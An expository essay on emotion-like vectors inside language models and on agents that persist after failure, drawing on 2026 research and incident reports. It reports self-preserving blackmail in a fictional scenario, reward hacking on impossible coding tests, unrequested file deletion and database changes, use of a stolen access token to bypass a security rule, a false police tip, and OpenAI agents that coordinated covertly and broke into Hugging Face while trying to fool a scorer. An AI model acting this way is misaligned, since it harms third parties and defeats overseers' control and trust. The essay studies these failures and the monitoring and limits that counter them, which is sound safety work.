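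The vectors also predicted the model's choices. The researchers offered it pairs from a list of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. It tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering it with one of those vectors while it read an option increased its preference for that option.

Anthropic claims that the vectors influence Claude's behaviour, which is enough for a functional emotion, but does not claim that Claude feels anything. The vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they represent the character's emotions, and they may return to representing Claude's own when the story ends.

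The vectors come from the first stage of training, but later training changes when they become active. In Sonnet 4.5, later training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, and intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

### Blackmail and cheating under pressure

In one experiment, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. From the company's emails, it learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, this version used blackmail 22% of the time. The released model rarely does this.

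The "desperate" vector first rose when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so the vector was representing his emotion. It rose again while the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail him. It returned to normal when the model went back to sending ordinary emails.

Steering the model by adding the "desperate" vector increased the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." A moderate amount of anger also led to more blackmail, but with a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

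Reducing the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common. This counts directly against the idea that removing unpleasant emotions removes nothing useful. Removing every unpleasant emotion from this model would remove both the desperation that pushed it towards blackmail and the nervousness that held it back. The effect would depend on which was stronger, as with fear and anger in soldiers.

The second experiment concerned reward hacking, which means passing a task's test without doing the task. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks whose requirements it could not honestly meet. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first program was correct but too slow. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and wrote a program that relied on that property.

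For example, if the numbers in every test list rise in equal steps, a program can pass every test by multiplying the length of the list by the average of its first and last numbers. For 3, 5, 7 and 9, this gives the correct total, 4 × 6 = 24. But users with irregular lists would get wrong totals, such as 46 instead of 35 for 3, 5, 7 and 20.

Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during Claude's first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

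The emotion was not always visible in the text. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they increased "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical, so a supervisor reading it would have seen no sign of pressure.

The coding result is a better guide than the blackmail result to what might go wrong at work. The blackmail scenario is artificial, and few email assistants will face anything like it. Impossible programming tasks are more common, since a faulty test or a missing file can make a task impossible by accident.

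### Relaxed and destructive

Anthropic suggested that strengthening representations of calm could make its models less likely to cheat at programming. Five days later, it published evidence that calm could also be harmful. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners, includes a study of destructive actions during software work.

The researchers collected records of internal coding sessions in which Claude had done something hard to reverse, either without permission or against an explicit instruction. In some, it had deleted files without being asked or overwritten another developer's work. In others, it had changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers cut each record off just before the destructive action and had an early version of Mythos Preview continue from there. They then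 repeated this while steering the model with vectors for emotions and personality traits.

At each point, the model could act at once or write out some reasoning first, and it was less likely to act destructively when it reasoned first. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" emotion pattern made it reason less often and act destructively more often. Adding the pattern for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

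The same pattern appeared in records without steering. On average, vectors for pleasant emotions were more active just before a destructive action than before a pause to think in an otherwise similar session, and vectors for unpleasant emotions were less active.

Anthropic calls the result "somewhat unexpected" and suspects that a similar process operates in people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood. On this account, pleasant emotions lead the model to act immediately, while unpleasant ones such as frustration and paranoia lead it to stop and think. Without frustration and paranoia, the model pushed through obstacles instead of consulting the user.

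Vectors for being "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" also made the model think more and take fewer destructive actions, so caution did not have to come from an unpleasant emotion. These traits were more active in the fully trained Mythos Preview than in the version trained only to predict text, while most of the emotion vectors had hardly changed. Developers may therefore be able to train a model to check its work without making it anxious.

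### Whether calm helps or harms

"Calm" and "peaceful" are nearly the same emotion, yet "calm" made a model safer and "peaceful" made a model more dangerous. The tasks may explain the difference. In the blackmail and coding experiments, the model was under threat or kept failing, and it reasoned its way to a harmful act. Calm probably helped by weakening the pressure on its reasoning. In the software sessions, the model usually went wrong by acting without thinking, and feeling peaceful gave it even less reason to check.

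The "nervous" result partly supports this explanation, because it suggests that hesitation protects people even when the model is under pressure. It also rules out the simpler explanation that an emotion's valence predicts whether it makes a model safer. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and tense, yet desperation encouraged blackmail and nervousness restrained it. Valence also does not predict how fear and anger affect people's willingness to take risks.

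This explanation is still a conjecture, because the experiments also used different models. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features inside Mythos Preview often changed during training, so the same emotion might affect two models differently. Steering one model with both "calm" and "peaceful" on both kinds of task would separate the two possibilities. Until someone runs that test, a developer who adds calm to fix one problem should check that it hasn't caused the other.

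A study of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, may help explain why calm might have mixed effects. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered the model along three dimensions of emotion instead of towards named emotions. The dimensions were valence, arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels).

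Sun and colleagues' method, E-STEER, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the emotion they assigned, and picked out the features that changed most. They could then turn each dimension up or down on a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 is neutral.

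Researchers tested safety with requests designed to draw out harmful answers. A mildly negative valence of −3 reduced the probability of an unsafe answer by 52.7% compared with neutral, so a risk of 20% would fall to about 9.5%. Mildly low arousal, also −3, reduced it by 21.7%. High dominance seemed to help even more, but at that setting the model gave many stock refusals, which are safe but not useful.

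Calm combines pleasant valence with low arousal. In Qwen3-8B, lower arousal made the model safer, but so did more negative valence, so the two parts of calm may have opposite effects on safety. Which effect is larger could depend on the task. If the same is true of Claude, the results for "calm" and "peaceful" would be less surprising.

Sun and colleagues also built an agent with separate modules for planning, checking plans and carrying them out. On multi-step questions, it succeeded most often with slightly negative valence, slightly high arousal and slightly high dominance:

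| Dimension | Best setting | Gain in success rate over neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −3 | 16.0% |
| Arousal | +3 | 16.7% |
| Dominance | +3 | 28.0% |

More extreme settings in either direction did worse. With valence at +6, the agent revised its plans 23.2% less often than in the neutral state, similar to how pleasant emotions reduced deliberation in Mythos Preview. The best arousal setting was slightly low for reducing harmful answers but slightly high for helping the agent finish its tasks.

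Sun and colleagues also steered random features, to check that the effect depended on the ones they had chosen. On a logic test, accuracy varied by 34.1% across the valence settings with the chosen features and by only 3.4% with random ones. The chosen features clearly affect accuracy, but they may not represent emotion. Sun and colleagues found them by assigning emotions in prompts, so some could represent playing a role, which is how models responded when Tak and colleagues told them to act afraid.

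### Whether the vectors drive behaviour

Steering changes a vector without changing the task, and the model's behaviour changes too. This partly answers the objection that the vectors only reflect the situation. On that view, deadlines and repeated failures activate "desperate" and also lead the model to cheat, but the vector doesn't cause the cheating.

But researchers can push a vector further than any ordinary situation would, so although steering proves that desperation can cause blackmail, it doesn't show how much of the original 22% came from desperation. To find out, researchers would have to remove only the desperation that the scenario produced and count the cases again. The records without steering help somewhat, because activation of the "desperate" vector rose just as the model turned to blackmail or cheating, but the deadline could have caused both.

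*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects instead that the vectors are too unlike human emotions. Each of Claude's emotions has a consistent pattern, whereas the same human emotion can involve different brain activity on different occasions. The paper also argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and speed of decision, while the vectors change what Claude writes without doing this. Its view of animal emotions is close to Cosmides and Tooby's account of fear.

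The Mythos Preview results weaken the second point a little. Emotion vectors changed whether that model paused to think before acting, which at least resembles a change in how quickly it decides. The vectors are still much simpler than a frightened person's response, but they matter for safety if they change what the agent does, and the steering experiments show that they can. Stanford's Luo Lab, which studies the brain, takes a similar position in a commentary. The lab considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about biological brains, but thinks a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for the models.

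Other models also have emotion vectors. Zhou and Tak and colleagues found directions for fear and other emotions in models from several developers. *Gemotions* repeats Anthropic's method, including the steering experiments, on Google's Gemma4-31B. It uses 171,000 stories, ten on each of 100 topics for every emotion. Google has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can check this work. Outsiders can't run the same checks on Claude.

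The premise that AI agents have no such states therefore looks false for language models, though not for simple trading programs.

### Warnings that did not stop the model

Claude took some reckless actions even though its internal activity contained a warning. In one session, a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied that it had done so before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

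A feature related to security risks became active when the model began this search and grew stronger as the model scanned the memory. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to reach the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. Some patients in the card game also made choices they knew were bad.

The researchers then amplified another feature from the same session, one for unsafe and risky code. This feature had already been active, but too weakly to change the outcome. With the feature amplified, the model often said the task was unsafe and refused to continue.

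This feature slightly resembles an emotion. The ten emotion vectors closest to it were all for unpleasant, intense states, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Still, the feature is reminiscent of Damasio's "alarm bell".

In some other situations, moderately amplifying the warning signal made misbehaviour more common, and only stronger amplification suppressed it. Anthropic's explanation is that a weak signal mainly activates the forbidden idea, while a strong one also activates its bad associations. A developer who strengthened such a signal slightly could therefore make the model behave worse.

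Reckless actions continued in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model from June 2026, describes a similar test. Models tend to repeat their own mistakes, so the researchers used records from several versions of Claude. They cut each record off before the damage occurred and let each model take up to eight further actions in a simulated computer system.

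Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8, which came between them. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more people, for example by changing a shared database instead of code on one machine. Such behaviour was rare, and Anthropic flagged 1% to 2% of sessions for it. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a week would still have 10 to 20 to investigate.

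Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more overeager than Opus 4.8, meaning that it more often bypassed safeguards and did more than the user had asked. In one simulated test, a security rule blocked the tool that the model needed to submit some code. The model found another employee's access token, described using it as "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. Panic played no obvious part in this, which suggests that recognising a risk and holding back because of it are separate abilities.

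### Teaching a model to look calm

Anthropic warns against training a model never to sound desperate, even if desperation leads it to cheat. Such training may leave the internal pattern in place and teach the model to mask it, and a habit of masking could spread into other kinds of deception. The steering experiments did not test this prediction, but they did show that desperation can affect a model's actions without appearing in its text. Such training could make this more common.

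Claude's words are a weak guide to its internal activity. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. The researchers measured the emotion vectors during each answer and had another model rate the emotion in the text. The correlation between the two was 0.46 for valence and only 0.18 for calm. Squared, these correlations mean the text accounted for about 21% of the variation in internal valence and 3% in internal calm.

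Both measures are imperfect, so a low correlation does not prove concealment. In the answers where the internal reading was much more negative than the text, the model often described an emotion without expressing it. For example, it wrote about "something that functions like resistance", which the rater read as curiosity.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In one session, a writer furious about drafting errors told the model, "I wish you were real so I could physically shake you." In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 accepted the criticisms as legitimate, but the tool's output for the same passage described the user as manipulative and abusive.

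The tool also found something like fatigue. During a very long session of speeding up code, its descriptions included "I'm tired, risk of errors increases". When the model decided to stop, they mentioned diminishing returns and "visual fatigue". The model's text never mentioned tiredness. A language model has no eyes, so the wording presumably comes from human writing. The tool can invent details, and Anthropic cautions against reading the descriptions as the model's thoughts.

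Stopping when further work brings little benefit can be sensible, and the opportunity cost account predicts that a tired person will do it. In another session, a user asked for an exhaustive search, but Mythos 5 stopped after a single query. The tool's descriptions referred to a budget for text that was about to run out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens (pieces of words) left. The earlier decision to stop may have been reasonable and this one was a mistake, but the user couldn't tell them apart because the model didn't give its reason either time.

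A person can often see that a colleague is tired or under pressure and offer help or check the work. If training removes the same social signals from a model's text, its supervisors lose that chance, because the text can sound friendly whether or not the work needs checking.

Developers could monitor the vectors instead of the text. Anthropic suggests that a spike in desperation or panic could trigger extra checks on what a model is doing. This would produce some false alarms, because the "desperate" vector also responds to other people's emotions, as it did to the executive's emails. An alarm set only for desperation could also have missed Mythos Preview deleting someone's files, because pleasant emotions preceded the model's destructive actions.

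The alarm would also become unreliable if developers rewarded the model for low readings, because the model might learn to cheat without activating the vector. Anthropic used internal readings to find and sometimes fix problems in the training of both Mythos models, but says it never used them as a reward.

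## Agents that keep trying after failure

Fatigue and frustration eventually lead most people to give up on a task they keep failing at. A language model working as an agent needs no sleep and can keep trying for days if nobody sets a limit. This helps when a task is long but possible. If the task is impossible, or the only way to finish it would harm someone, the agent needs another reason to stop.

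### Eleven days of work

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. For years the team had fixed memory errors one at a time, and Sumner was "tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes". His worry was a human signal to stop working that way, and it led to the rewrite.

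The agents worked in groups of four. One copy of Claude wrote code, two reviewed it for faults, and the fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 16 groups worked at once. The first full draft didn't run, and one check listed about 16,000 errors.

The agents worked through them. In the first full round of tests, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. After 11 days the whole test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and nobody had skipped or deleted a test. The model usage cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

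Persistence suited this job because the task was possible, and the error lists and tests showed whether the agents were making progress. Sumner also watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they made mistakes. Early on, agents sharing a folder ran commands that could discard one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands.

Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. This was close to reward hacking. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. An agent that doesn't tire can also persist with a bad method, and in this case a person noticed and corrected it. Nobody ran the project without the reviewers, so it's unclear how much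 they contributed.

### A break-in during an evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of security exercises. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken that way, and some agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but one of them concluded that its exercise was impossible and then found a way to leave messages where others could read them. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

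Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the secret codes without attacking the programs. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject codes generated this way. Hundreds of agents tried to learn how to fool the scorer. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. They reached several private databases and code repositories.

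The agents were apparently wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not read their records, so they could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. A tired person might have done that on the first evening and stopped, which would still have been cheating but would not have affected Hugging Face.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of them took the lockout for a temporary fault and decided to wait until access came back.

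### Claude on real websites

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases that October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- using a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid a limit on Claude's own browsing tool
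- submitting a sensitive form on a real website

In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made a different kind of mistake when it sent police an invented tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of them was about the murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated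 it.

The model had not run into an obstacle, so persistence doesn't explain the false tip. A person doing the same exercise would probably have imagined the detective or the victim's family reading the tip, and been too ashamed to press the button.

### What would have stopped a person

Tiredness would probably have slowed human attackers at Hugging Face, but it might not have ended the attack, because people can work in shifts. The agents did something similar. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same exercise and a much larger budget, and which then directed hundreds of others.

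Fear of punishment would have been a stronger restraint. A person who breaks into a company's servers risks prison, but the agents' written reasoning rarely mentioned people finding out. The agents responded mostly to dangers that affected their own scores. When one agent tried a risky experiment on its own system and never reported back, others warned everyone not to repeat it, and the group became more cautious. Another agent cancelled an experiment because it thought the chance of spoiling its own task was too high.

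The agents also showed something like embarrassment, apologising on the message board after raising false alarms. When one asked whether it should e-mail a researcher for access to some data, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. But more often the group encouraged bad behaviour. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90% joined in. One reasoned that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task but concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

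Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts had little effect. One agent refused to take part, and another kept its stolen access but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The counts are approximate because the researchers used AI agents to search about 1,300 very long records, and they warn that these search agents made mistakes.

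### Isolation, training or missing fear

Better isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what they were trying to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It had the same access in the other 34 runs, so internet access makes this behaviour possible but does not always lead to it.

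The model might also have thought that everything it touched was part of a simulation. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the company had misunderstood an arrangement with a testing partner and left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In a September follow-up, Anthropic edited the record of one of these runs to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. In some of the original incidents, models had tried to stop the task, so they had some stopping signals.

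Training that rewards finished tasks is a plausible cause of this persistence, though the evidence is indirect. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model that Wijk and colleagues call "highly-persistent". Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the model's behaviour, and OpenAI withheld some details of the training. One researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they were so quick to take orders from one another.

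The training and the absence of fear may be much the same explanation. An agent that loses nothing by harming others has no reason to learn anything like a fear of doing so, and the driving agents had little reason to because their penalties for collisions were small. The training explanation is more useful because it suggests what developers should change. Neither explanation has been tested directly. To do that, researchers would need to give similar agents the same impossible tasks after training them differently, or while steering them towards fear.

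### Frustration under repeated rejection

These agents may also well have had something like emotions. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board. Another, under pressure to sacrifice its own chances for the group, wrote in an "emotional check" that its gut advised against the plan, then went ahead with it. Such language could be imitation, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity.

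Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied frustration more systematically. They gave nine models from seven families various tasks and rejected every answer. Some were number puzzles with no solution, and others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. In the longest version, the user replied seven times that the answer was wrong. Another model scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10, and 5 or more counted as high.

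Google's Gemma 27B reached a high distress score in over 70% of the longest conversations. Its average score rose from 1.5 in the first response to 5.5 in the eighth, and a few responses broke down into capital letters and strings of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also showed distress but stayed coherent. Every model from another developer reached a high score in less than 1% of the longest conversations, and Claude's worst outbursts were words like "ugh".

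The difference seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma and two models from other developers, Qwen and OLMo, expressed similar amounts of frustration. When the researchers had the finished models continue a response from a neutral starting point, Gemma introduced high frustration 6% of the time and the other two never did. So whether an AI agent sounds frustrated depends partly on which developer trained its model.

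Telling Gemma to stay calm helped only partly. It lowered the average score in short conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses were still highly frustrated. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. They used only 280 pairs, each containing a calm and a frustrated response to the same puzzle. High-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3% on average, including on tasks unlike the puzzles, and performance on mathematics and reasoning tests did not drop. Signs of negative emotion inside the model also fell, which is some evidence that the training did more than hide it.

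The retraining was better at preventing breakdowns than at stopping those already under way. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through a breakdown, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration.

Frustration did not reliably make these models stop. The right response to an unsolvable puzzle is to say that it has no solution and stop, and in a few distressed responses the models did say this. In one case, Gemini said it would no longer respond to being told it was wrong. Mostly, though, the models criticised themselves and carried on. Soligo and colleagues also cite a report that Gemini deleted a user's whole project after a similar episode, much as a frustrated person can quit destructively. In Claude, the "desperate" vector becomes more active after repeated failures and makes cheating more likely.

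The study did not measure whether a calmer Gemma gives up at a better time. Its ability tests used problems that have answers, so they can't show whether Gemma recognises a problem that has none.

### Getting worse without getting tired

Language models make more mistakes in long sessions, though not because they are tired. This is partly because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, even if its accuracy stays constant. To detect a real decline, researchers have to check whether accuracy on each step falls as the session goes on.

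In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to look up words and keep a running total of the numbers. Accuracy on each step fell as the session went on. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes later, as if they were continuing a pattern. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

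Another study that year, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by Philippe Laban and colleagues, compared giving a model all its instructions at once with revealing them over several messages. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models tended to commit to an answer too early and seldom recovered from a mistake.

All these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones can finish much longer tasks. Still, Sumner divided Bun's rewrite into small jobs, so it did not depend on one agent staying accurate for 11 days. The reviewers checked the code without seeing the writer's earlier reasoning.

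A tired person usually notices their work getting worse. They realize they have read the same line three times, and can take a break or ask someone to check their work. On the opportunity-cost account, fatigue reflects what else the person could be doing, so it can arrive before the work suffers. A model may write its hundredth answer as confidently as its first, with no sign that it has become less reliable. A model is easier to refresh than a person, because a new session with a short, accurate summary removes the old mistakes at once, but someone has to know when to start one.

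### Limits that designers can add

Designers can build in stopping signals of their own, of which the simplest is a limit on retries. A rough calculation shows where to set it. Suppose 65% of tasks are possible, close to the estimate for ExploitGym, and each attempt at a possible task succeeds 20% of the time. After *n* failures, the probability that the task is possible is

0.65 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.65 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.35)

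and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is a fifth of that:

| Failures so far | Chance that the task is possible | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 13% |
| 5 | 38% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 17% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 9% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4% |

If the benefit of success is 50 times the downside of an attempt, another attempt is worthwhile only while its chance of success is above 2%. The agent should therefore stop after 13 failures. If attempts have no downside for the agent, it should never stop. The limit should be higher for an agent that learns from each failure, since its later attempts are better than its first.

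Many agents already have a fixed budget of time or text, but this can encourage them to take risks when the budget is nearly gone. On the ExploitGym message board, agents looked for others that had almost run out and persuaded them to try experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks, since they had little left to lose. Animals with low energy reserves can face a similar choice. A designer could reduce this risk by removing an agent's more dangerous permissions as its budget runs down.

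Other limits work from outside the agent. On 31 August Anthropic announced a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, whether or not the model has doubts. After the false tip and similar cases, the company turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

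An agent also needs a way to ask for help. Some of the few agents that considered reporting the Hugging Face attack saw no easy way to reach a human. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measured the effect of giving models such an option. Its programming tasks had tests altered to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. When models could instead flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option made less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.
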